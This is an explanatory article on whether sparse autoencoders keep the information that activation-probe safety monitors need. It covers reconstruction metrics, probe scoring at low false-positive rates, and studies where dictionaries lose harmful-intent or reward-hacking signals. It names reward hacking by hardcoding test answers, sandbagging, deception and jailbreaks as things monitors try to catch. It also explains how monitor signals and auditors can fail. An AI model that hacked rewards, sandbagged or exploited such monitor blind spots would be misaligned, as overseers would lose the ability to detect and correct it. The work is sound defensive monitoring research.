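# Training sparse autoencoders to keep the information safety monitors need

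## What are sparse autoencoders and activation probes?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of active features. Researchers train it without labels, on internal states recorded while the model processes ordinary text, and use it mostly to find out which concepts the model represents. An activation probe is simpler. It is a classifier, usually linear, that takes the same internal state and scores it for one property, such as whether the user is asking for something harmful. Training a probe requires labeled examples, though often not many. Both tools come from interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks. Some developers already run probes as safety monitors on live traffic.

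### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector called an activation, written $x$. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that takes little compute to study, $x$ has 768 numbers. In large models, it can have tens of thousands.

Dictionaries and probes usually take their activations from the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a running sum of the token's initial embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the sum as input and adds its output back to the sum. Information stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. The residual stream is therefore a convenient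 source of activations, because one vector contains the contributions of all the layers before it.

The 768 numbers mean little individually, because rotating the whole space, along with the weights that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, as Elhage and colleagues note. A direction, which is a fixed way of weighting and adding the numbers, can carry meaning, so that the dot product of $x$ with the direction measures how strongly some concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false because some features have other shapes, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2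 small. The weak version is very hard to refute, and the survey argues that it hardly counts as a hypothesis until the model, layer, feature and dataset are specified.

An experiment in the same survey supports this complaint. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello. Classifiers for "black stone or white stone" were 62% to 75% accurate. Changing the definition to "my stone or your stone" raised accuracy to 99%. So whether harmful intent is a direction depends on the model, the layer and the definition of harm.

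### The sparse autoencoder

A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that any one token involves only a few of these concepts. If so, it should be possible to learn many more directions than there are dimensions and describe each activation as a sum of a few of them.

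The machinery is two matrix multiplications with a filter in between:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The encoder on the left turns the activation into a sparse code $z$, a long vector with nearly all its entries at zero. The function $\sigma$ sets those entries to zero. Each coordinate $z_i$ is a latent, and each latent has its own learned direction $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix. The decoder on the right multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results. Strictly speaking, the dictionary is the set of directions $d_i$, but people also use the word for the whole trained autoencoder, which is the more useful sense. The best-known latent, from a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased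 its strength by hand, the model's output drifted towards the bridge.

The output $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. It is never perfect, and the part it misses is the error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Training tries to keep that error small and the code sparse at the same time, through a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the squared length of the error, and its average over many tokens is the mean squared error, or MSE. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that grows as the code gets less sparse. Neither term refers to harm, deception or any other such property. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that, for a given training method and dictionary size, more sparsity normally means worse reconstruction.

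Four ways of enforcing sparsity dominate the literature.

- L1 takes $S(z)$ to be the sum of the latents' strengths, which drives weak latents to zero but also shrinks the strong ones and so hurts the reconstruction.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used on GPT-4, drops the penalty and simply keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token.
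- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a batch of $n$ tokens a shared budget of $n \times k$ latents, so that some tokens get one and others more than eighty.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, leaves anything above it untouched, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

In all four, squared error determines how a dictionary uses its few active latents, and this matters more here than their differences. Many recipes add a small extra term to revive dead latents, which have stopped activating altogether. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures.

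*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) trained BatchTopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8, where a block is one round of attention and feed-forward computation. Each activation has 768 numbers and each dictionary has 16,384 latents, about 21 per dimension. For every token, the encoder computes 16,384 candidate strengths and discards all but about 32, and the decoder has to rebuild the 768 numbers from those. The two matrices together hold about 25 million weights. By comparison, OpenAI's largest GPT-4 dictionary, from Gao and colleagues, had 16 million latents.

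Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. In Deshpande's ordinary dictionaries it came out at about 31, slightly under the training budget of 32, probably because BatchTopK swaps its batch rule for a fixed threshold once training is over. The other number is the normalised mean squared error, or NMSE, which divides the squared error by the total squared size of the activations:

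$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\sum \|x\|_2^2}.$$

An NMSE of 0.1 means that a tenth of the activations' squared size has ended up in the error term. Gao and colleagues divide instead by the error one would make by always guessing the average activation. If the average is far from zero, the same dictionary looks worse on their version, so figures from different papers do not always compare. (Deshpande subtracts an average activation before training, which should bring the two versions close together.)

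A dictionary can have a low L0 and a low reconstruction error without being a good one. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example in which a dictionary with unlimited latents assigns one to every possible activation. It could reach an L0 of 1 and perfect reconstruction but have no structure worth looking at.

### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe consists of a weight vector $w$, with one weight per number in the activation $x$, and a constant $b$. Its score is $w \cdot x + b$. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises a flag, which may block the request, send it to a human or trigger a slower, more careful classifier. The model already computes $x$, so the probe adds only a dot product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to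 judge the same prompts.

The most common way to find $w$ is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores separate labelled positive examples from negative ones. An even simpler way is to subtract the average activation of the benign prompts from that of the harmful prompts. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, did this with 100 prompts of each kind on twelve small models and separated the two kinds almost perfectly.

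A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, so the probe's designer must also choose whether to average the scores, take the highest, or use only the last token. An average can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. The choice also changes the direction that the probe finds. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, taking the maximum over the prompt and taking the last token gave directions 73° apart at the same layer, but each still separated harmful from benign prompts well when applied to the activations used to find the other. A test of whether a dictionary has kept harmfulness information therefore shouldn't assume that there is a single harmfulness direction.

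Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods, but a monitor in use needs a strict threshold to limit false alarms. A service that handles a million harmless requests a day and wrongly flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms daily. Careful papers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as the share of harmful prompts a probe flags when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of benign ones.

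Methods with similar AUROC can catch very different shares of harmful prompts at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer's best method had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The plain difference of averages had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught 70.6%, and a deployed safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%. In Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, applying a direction from the base model to the chat version gave an AUROC only 0.057 lower than the chat version's own direction, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. Someone who measures damage to a signal by AUROC alone could miss a loss this large.

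Another problem is that a threshold chosen on one dataset may not work on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports such a failure, and also reports that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set.

### Where a monitor can read

Once a dictionary is trained, a monitor can take as input the raw activation $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, or the latents $z$. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried all three to detect harmful intent. They found that probes on reconstructions did worse than probes on raw activations when the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts.

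A sparse autoencoder can lose information because the encoder computes $z$ from $x$ alone, and the decoder computes $\hat{x}$ from $z$ alone. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe a sender who transmits only the code and a receiver who must rebuild the activation from it. The receiver cannot recover anything the code omits. If a probe already trained on $x$ is applied to $\hat{x}$, its score on each token changes by $w \cdot e$, the part of the error term that lies along the probe's direction.

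Latents and reconstruction are not equivalent, though. Putting the decoder's formula into the probe's gives

$$w \cdot \hat{x} + b = (w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + b) + \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, z_i ,$$

so every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the latents, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on latent $i$. The converse fails. In the GPT-2 example a probe on the latents has 16,384 weights to choose freely and a probe on the reconstruction has 768, so a signal can be present in the latents and out of a linear probe's reach in $\hat{x}$. The encoder is nonlinear too, which means that a property with no clean direction in $x$ may be easier to pick out from the latents. What the latents cannot do is contain information that $x$ lacks.

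None of this affects a monitor that reads $x$ directly, because its scores don't depend on the dictionary. A dictionary can hurt detection only if the monitor, or the person who audits it, relies on the latents or the reconstruction. Some do use them. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to monitor the topics of a model's text, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists sparse autoencoder features among the tools it used to investigate the model's behaviour before release. The problem is harder for auditors, who can be misled even when the monitor doesn't use the dictionary. Suppose a probe on $x$ flags a conversation and a human checks the active latents to see why. If the signal that triggered the probe went into the error term, the latents will show nothing suspicious, and the auditor may dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

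How much of what a safety probe can detect in an activation remains in the latents and reconstruction of a sparse autoencoder trained only for sparsity and accurate reconstruction? Can a different loss keep more of it, including signals of threats nobody thought to label, with acceptable trade-offs?

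## How can one measure what a dictionary loses?

Developers usually publish a dictionary's NMSE and the rise in the model's next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Both are easy to compute and need no labels, but they average over everything in the activation, and a safety signal may be a very small part of that. Probes allow more specific measurements, though the results depend a good deal on how one uses them.

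### Reconstruction error

NMSE counts all error equally. If harmful intent accounts for 0.1% of the activations' squared size, a dictionary that deletes it and changes nothing else has an NMSE only 0.001 higher, which nobody would notice. Harmful intent also doesn't have to lie where activations vary most. In the twelve small models that Llorente-Saguer tested, the harm direction was nearly perpendicular (about 82°) to the direction along which benign prompts vary most.

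Massive activations make NMSE even less informative. These are enormous values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text, and they can put nearly all the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, use Gao and colleagues' version of NMSE under the name fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If the dominant direction holds a share $s$ of the variance, then

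$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = s\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-s)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}}$ is close to zero and the published FVU understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about $1/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem, because the dominant direction's share drops from 97% to 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays above 99% without the first token, so one has to remove the direction itself before computing the error.

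Even where massive activations aren't a problem, better reconstruction may not improve probes. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tuned a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small open research model, until it reconstructed activations more accurately. Probes on the full set of latents then averaged 93.71% accuracy over eight tasks, compared with 93.69% before fine-tuning.

### Next-token loss

The other standard test replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at one layer and measures how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* reports this rise along with two other metrics, KL divergence and loss recovered. KL divergence measures how much the substitution changes the model's whole distribution over next tokens. Loss recovered is the fraction of the loss increase from zeroing the activation that the dictionary avoids. It tends to make a dictionary look better than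 it is, because zeroing a layer severely damages the model's predictions. If zeroing raises the loss by 8 bits per token, a dictionary that recovers 95% of that increase still raises the loss by 0.4 bits.

These measures improve on NMSE in that they count an error only if it changes what the later layers compute. But they average over ordinary text, where harmful requests and rigged code are rare. A signal that matters to a monitor may also barely affect the next-token prediction.

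Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the substitution test into a statistical guarantee. They first run calibration text through the dictionary and collect every latent that becomes active. Then they bound the original model's expected loss on new text, $R(M)$, by going through the dictionary:

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta .$$

Here $R(h)$ is the model's loss when it runs on reconstructions built only from the collected latents, $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss due to reconstruction, $\eta$ is the chance that a new text needs a latent outside the collection, and $\Delta$ is the width of the loss's possible range. They estimate $R(h)$, $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ on held-out text, add a margin for the finite sample, and issue a certificate if the total is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. They acknowledge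 that testing the model directly could bound $R(M)$ more tightly, but that would give no information about the dictionary.

GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed certification with 2,000 to about 5,000 test sequences. In Llama-3-8B, layer 30 passed easily, but layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not pass with any amount of data.

The standard is low, however. At layer 30, the reconstruction still added 0.9 bits to the loss and changed the model's top prediction for a third of tokens. At layer 4, the top prediction stayed the same for less than 1% of tokens. That result is so poor that the test may be partly responsible, since it keeps a fixed number of the largest latents whether or not the dictionary was trained that way. The certificate also covers only average next-token loss, so a dictionary could receive one even if it lost every safety signal in the activation.

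### Splitting a fixed probe's score

To measure one particular signal, take a probe already trained on $x$ and leave it unchanged. Because $x = \hat{x} + e$,

$$w\cdot x + b = (w\cdot\hat{x} + b) + w\cdot e .$$

The bracketed term is the score on the reconstruction, and $w\cdot e$ is the error term's contribution. This split is exact for every token and every dictionary, and it requires no training. To measure the effect on detection, one can average each part separately over the harmful and benign examples, then subtract one average from the other. The constant $b$ cancels, and the gap between the classes' mean scores splits into a part that the reconstruction keeps and a part that it loses.

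*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a split of this kind in an appendix. The split uses a probe for reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding the expected answers but fails hidden tests. Another team had released the probe, which reads the last generated token at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. On examples contrasting hardcoded with correct solutions, the probe's margin was 3.84 on the raw activations. The dictionary's reconstruction kept 1.00 of this (26%) and lost the other 2.84 (74%) to the error term.

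They also deleted latents to see which ones the probe depended on. Removing those most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its verdicts on the reconstruction and almost none on the raw activation. Removing a different set of 50 latents, chosen by training a mask to reproduce the probe's score, flipped 32.7% of verdicts on the reconstruction and 2.1% on the raw activation. An auditor who looked only at the reconstruction would think these latents explained the probe's verdicts, even though the monitor's actual scores hardly depended on them.

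The dictionary may not have been a fair choice. It came from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's set of dictionaries for its own models. The team trained the Qwen3-8B dictionaries on the base model, but the probe reads the post-trained model. The training text was an in-house sample of pretraining data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which offers dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, lists the Qwen-Scope data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check how much of it was code. The Qwen team also released versions with 50 and 100 active latents per token, and the appendix doesn't specify which one was used.

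Still, these dictionaries lose a lot even under conditions that suit them. When Delisle and Tan ran them on the base model with Wikipedia text and excluded the massive activations, the layer-18 versions left 28% to 33% of the variance unexplained. The loss seems to have been larger for the reward-hacking signal. If the dictionary shrank everything along the probe's direction to 26% of its length, the squared error along that direction would be $0.74^2$, or 55%. One experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the mismatched model, the code or the signal itself. Repeating the split with a dictionary trained on the post-trained model's activations on code would help.

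In the main text, Tiwari and colleagues define the margin as $w\cdot x$, not as the gap between classes. If the appendix uses the same definition, some of the missing 2.84 could be a constant shared by all examples, which a monitor could compensate for by moving its threshold. An AUROC on the reconstructions would have settled this.

Even a split of the class gap can make an easily corrected change look like a severe loss. Suppose benign scores average 0, harmful scores average 3 and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of benign examples. If a dictionary shrinks every score to 26% of its size, harmful scores average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the monitor catches practically nothing. But the order of the examples is the same, so the AUROC is unchanged, and lowering the threshold to 0.61 fully restores the monitor's performance. A fixed probe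 shows what would happen to an existing monitor if its input were switched to $\hat{x}$, but finding out whether the signal is still there requires training a new probe.

### Refitting the probe

A refitted probe can take the reconstruction, all the latents, or only $k$ latents as input, where $k$ is small. In the last case, the designer must first choose the latents. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) picks those whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, then fits a linear probe to them alone. With $k = 1$, this resembles a human auditor scanning a list of active latents for a suspicious one.

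Whatever the input, the score means little without a probe on $x$ for comparison. An accuracy of 90% on the reconstruction sounds fine until one learns that the raw activation gave 99%. Let $L(r)$ be the lowest average log-loss that a linear probe can achieve from a representation $r$, estimated on held-out examples. (Log-loss penalises a probe for giving the right answer a low probability.) The excess risk

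$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x)$$

is then what the dictionary costs the probe. With base-2 logarithms it comes out in bits per example. For a property that half the examples have, guessing costs 1 bit. If the best probe on $x$ has a log-loss of 0.15 and the best probe on $\hat{x}$ has 0.40, the dictionary has lost 0.25 of the 0.85 bits that a linear probe could use. Deshpande's readout distortion extends the comparison between refitted probes to many prediction targets at once.

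Excess risk is a difference in usable information, a concept from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Usable information is how far a representation lowers the log-loss of predictors from some limited family, such as linear probes. With no limit on the family, it becomes ordinary mutual information $I$. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then applies. For any property $Y$, since the encoder sees only $x$ and the decoder sees only $z$,

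$$I(Y;\hat{x}) \le I(Y;z) \le I(Y;x) .$$

A dictionary therefore can't increase mutual information, but it can increase linearly usable information. In the same way, decrypting a message adds no information, but it makes the message usable to a reader who couldn't break the code.

On a small scale, a sparse autoencoder's latents can make a property linearly readable when it isn't in the activation. Suppose the activation contains a number $u$, and the property is present when $u$ is $1$ or $-1$ and absent when $u$ is $0$. No threshold on $u$ separates the two cases, so a linear probe on $u$ fails. If the dictionary has one latent for the positive part of $u$ and another for the negative part, their sum is $|u|$, and a linear probe on the latents is perfect. The decoder subtracts the second latent from the first to rebuild $u$, so a linear probe on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ fails too.

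An excess risk near zero can therefore hide a real loss if the dictionary has discarded one part of a signal and made another part easier to read. A method from *Conditional probing* (2021) can detect this loss by measuring how much a probe improves when it receives a second representation in addition to a baseline. When the baseline is $\hat{x}$ and the second representation is $x$, the improvement measures what the error term contributes beyond the reconstruction.

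Probes on all the latents can also hide a loss that matters to people who read latents individually. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show why with a simplified linear autoencoder. Its directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, all perpendicular and of length 1, its code is $z = W^\top x$ and its reconstruction is $WW^\top x$. Now replace $W$ by $WQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The reconstruction stays the same, because

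$$WQ\,(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top ,$$

but the code becomes $Q^\top z$. A probe with weights $a$ on the old code has an exact equivalent with weights $Q^\top a$ on the new one, so a probe on all the latents detects no difference. A probe on a few latents may lose nearly everything. If one latent separates the classes by 3 standard deviations and the rotation spreads that signal evenly over 100 latents with equal noise, each has a separation of 0.3. The AUROC of the best single latent drops from 0.98 to 0.58.

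Real dictionaries can't rotate this freely, because sparsity penalises spreading a signal over many latents. Still, by this argument, a dictionary can reconstruct accurately despite such a loss. Gupte and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia-160M. They trained the model for five generations on text written by its own predecessors, fine-tuned the original dictionary on each generation, and compared it with a control in which the model received the same amount of real text. Fine-tuning restored most of the reconstruction quality and the accuracy of probes on all latents, but probes on only the top one, two or five latents remained worse than in the control. In Gemma-2-2B the results varied by layer and by measure.

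### Detection at low false-positive rates

Log-loss and AUROC both average over thresholds that no monitor would use, which can hide differences in performance at the thresholds monitors do use. For example, suppose benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, while the share of harmful examples caught at a 1% false-positive rate is $\Phi(d - 2.33)$.

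| Separation $d$ | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 46% |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 57% | 28% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |

If a dictionary reduces the separation from 3 to 2, the AUROC drops by only 0.06, but the monitor catches half as many harmful examples, or less than a third as many if it is limited to one false alarm per thousand.

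Real scores don't follow this model exactly, so the AUROC isn't a reliable way to compute the detection rate. For the nine-billion-parameter classifier in Llorente-Saguer's comparison, the formula gives a detection rate of about 44% at 1% false positives, but the actual rate was 30%.

Measuring at such low rates takes many benign examples. Llorente-Saguer's test set had 750, made up of 500 everyday instructions and 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful. One percent of 750 is seven or eight prompts, so a few odd ones can move the threshold. Llorente-Saguer therefore resampled the test set 1,000 times with replacement to get confidence intervals. A comparison between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ should use the same resampled prompts for both, so that much of the chance variation cancels. It should also report two detection rates for $\hat{x}$, one with the threshold chosen on $x$ and one with the threshold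 reset on benign reconstructions.

### Controls and repeat runs

A probe can succeed by detecting an incidental difference between harmful and benign prompts. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the harmful prompts used for training all ended in a full stop and the benign ones almost never did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. A dictionary could therefore have passed the test by preserving information about full stops. To prevent this, Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and tested on harmful and benign prompts from sources not used in training.

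The benchmarks have problems too. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard test suite for dictionaries, includes reconstruction measures, probes on a few latents and several tests that delete latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the *SAEBench* tests by repeating them with new random seeds, following dictionaries through training, and scoring dictionaries trained on artificial data whose true features are known.

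The worst results came from two tests that delete latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains probes for related classes, such as different professions, deletes the latents that matter most to one probe, and measures whether that probe loses more accuracy than the others. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased probe, such as one that confuses profession with gender, then deletes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both tests fell as the dictionaries trained.

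Repeating the tests on one unchanged dictionary for Gemma-2-2B showed how much of a score can be noise. With 50 latents deleted, TPP averaged 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to tell them apart reliably. The most dependable test used probes on five latents, in a version with 113 datasets, where the smallest reliable difference was 0.008 on an average accuracy of 0.800. Chanin trained four similar variants of a dictionary with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance. Four of those seven were reconstruction measures. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

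The artificial data had 16,384 known features and the dictionaries had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that the dictionaries would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. For concepts built wholly or partly from those features, probe accuracy on a few latents correlated with the true quality of the dictionary, with rank correlations from 0.48 to 0.87. For concepts built entirely from the rarer features, which served as a control, the correlations were weak or negative. TPP failed this control. With 100 latents deleted, its scores correlated more strongly with dictionary quality for the features the dictionaries weren't expected to learn (0.75) than for the features they were expected to learn (0.46). SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

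The control is the interesting case for safety work because deception and reward hacking are presumably rare in the text that dictionaries train on, so they may well be among the features a dictionary doesn't learn. Easy tasks won't reveal whether a dictionary has missed them. On the artificial data, when the task involved a single feature from the frequent group, probes on 16 latents were more than 99% accurate for nearly every dictionary, even though the dictionaries differed widely in how well they had recovered the true directions.

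A dictionary with random weights is another useful control because it shows how much a probe can do without learned features. Chanin notes that Korznikov and colleagues found random baselines that matched trained dictionaries on some standard tests. Training the dictionary more than once also helps. When Delisle and Tan retrained a GPT-2 dictionary with a different seed, an average of 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no close match in the new run. A finding that one latent carries a safety signal may therefore hold only for one training run.

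### A checklist

1. Choose a dictionary trained on the same version of the model that the monitor reads, and measure its NMSE on the kind of text the monitor will see, leaving out massive activations.
2. Split the fixed probe's class gap between $\hat{x}$ and $e$, and report the AUROC on $\hat{x}$ next to it.
3. Refit probes on $x$, $\hat{x}$, all latents and a few latents, with the same labelled examples and the same care in tuning.
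4. Report detection at a false-positive rate the monitor could afford, with confidence intervals and with hard benign prompts in the test set.
5. Test on data from sources that the probe has never seen.
6. Repeat everything with a random dictionary and with at least one retrained dictionary.

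## How much safety-relevant signal do existing dictionaries lose?

Few published experiments meet even half of that checklist. In the most direct measurement for a safety property, from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in raw activations, reconstructions and latents. Work from 2026 covers other models and properties, but most of it tests probes on a few latents. Such a probe can fail even when the reconstruction has kept the signal.

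### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

The DeepMind team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Google's nine-billion-parameter model, and read its activations at layer 20, where probes were most reliable. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

For training, the team took harmful requests from the standard test set HarmBench and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A probe could separate these by tone alone, so the team made the task harder. They added jailbreaks (text meant to stop a model from refusing) to some harmful requests. They also turned harmful-sounding text into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words it contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 held-out examples of the same kind.

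The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples and differed in every respect the team could easily change. Its prompts came from different sources, including a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also used two jailbreaks the probes had never seen and new harmless tasks (repeating the text in capitals and finding synonyms for its key words).

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the held-out examples and about 0.999 out of distribution. The team then trained new probes on the reconstructions. The table gives the drop in performance relative to the raw probe, presumably in AUROC, since the team used that metric for the raw probe.

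| Dictionary | Training set | Ordinary test set | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The original dictionary's loss was about 27 times as large out of distribution as on the ordinary test set. Someone who ran only the ordinary test would have concluded that the dictionary kept nearly everything.

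A drop of 0.048 means that the probe misranks about one in twenty pairs of harmful and benign prompts, up from one in a thousand. Under the normal model from the previous section, the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate would fall from 98% to about 50%. On the ordinary test set, the share would still be about 96%. These are rough conversions, and the study doesn't give detection rates to check them against.

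DeepMind had trained the original dictionaries for its chat models on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, so the training data contained no conversations with the model. To correct for this, the team tried retraining from scratch on chat data, fine-tuning the existing dictionaries on it, and randomly resetting some latents before fine-tuning to make room for new concepts. All three approaches did about equally well. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so missing training data can't be the whole explanation.

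Fine-tuning may not have helped the reconstructions at all. If half of the 3,850 examples were harmful, sampling error alone would give each AUROC near 0.95 a standard error of about 0.004. The loss of 0.048 is far larger than that, but the improvement from 0.048 to 0.039 is only about twice the standard error. Many of the prompts also share a jailbreak or a transformation, so there are effectively fewer than 3,850 independent examples. The team also suspected that its setup was noisy.

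### Missing signal or a badly chosen direction?

A probe on reconstructions can do badly on new data because the dictionary removed the signal, or because the signal is still there but the probe learned a direction that works only on its training data. The DeepMind figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

Deception probes show how large the second effect can be, even with no dictionary involved. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-play scenarios in which the model either lied or told the truth. They tested these probes on three other datasets, two about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading sets and only 0.606 on sandbagging. When they trained probes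 on the target datasets themselves, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, the AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations did contain a usable signal.

A probe can learn to detect sandbagging from role-play data if it uses only a suitable subset of the directions. Yoo and Skapars used labelled target examples to pick a small subset of the 100 directions, 14 on average for sandbagging, and then trained on role-play alone within that subset. The AUROC on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832.

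The same could have happened with Gemma's reconstructions. If the dictionary weakened the general signal for harmful intent but kept the surface differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, a probe newly trained on its reconstructions would rely more on the surface differences. One could test this by training a probe on some of the out-of-distribution reconstructions, testing it on the rest, and doing the same with raw activations. If the gap disappeared, more varied training data for the probe would solve the problem; otherwise, the dictionary would have to change. Either way, detection gets worse for a monitor trained on the usual data.

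The reward-hacking probe from the previous section kept only 26% of its margin on the reconstruction, but nobody retrained it, so the same question remains open for this probe.

### Better reconstruction, same accuracy

In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (June 2026), better reconstruction did not improve probe accuracy. Squared error fell by 35%, and the rise in next-token loss from using the reconstruction fell by 45%, but probe accuracy stayed at 93.7%, and no single task changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that dictionaries lose signal because they reconstruct imperfectly.

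The tasks were to identify professions, product categories, review sentiment, programming languages, news topics and human languages. The original dictionary probably already kept nearly all the information a linear probe needed for these tasks, so the extra accuracy likely went into parts of the activation that didn't matter for them. Without a probe on raw activations for comparison, we can't tell how much there was to recover. The probes also read all 16,384 latents, not the reconstruction, and the test data resembled the training data. DeepMind's reconstructions would have looked almost perfect under those conditions too. The result is therefore weak evidence about detecting harmful intent under a new jailbreak.

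### Limiting the probe to a few latents

The original reason for using sparse autoencoders in probes was that such probes might generalise better than ordinary ones. A probe on raw activations can use any incidental difference between the classes. If a dictionary had latents for concepts such as danger and violence, a probe restricted to a few of them should have fewer incidental differences to use. Smith and colleagues expected this advantage to appear on out-of-distribution data.

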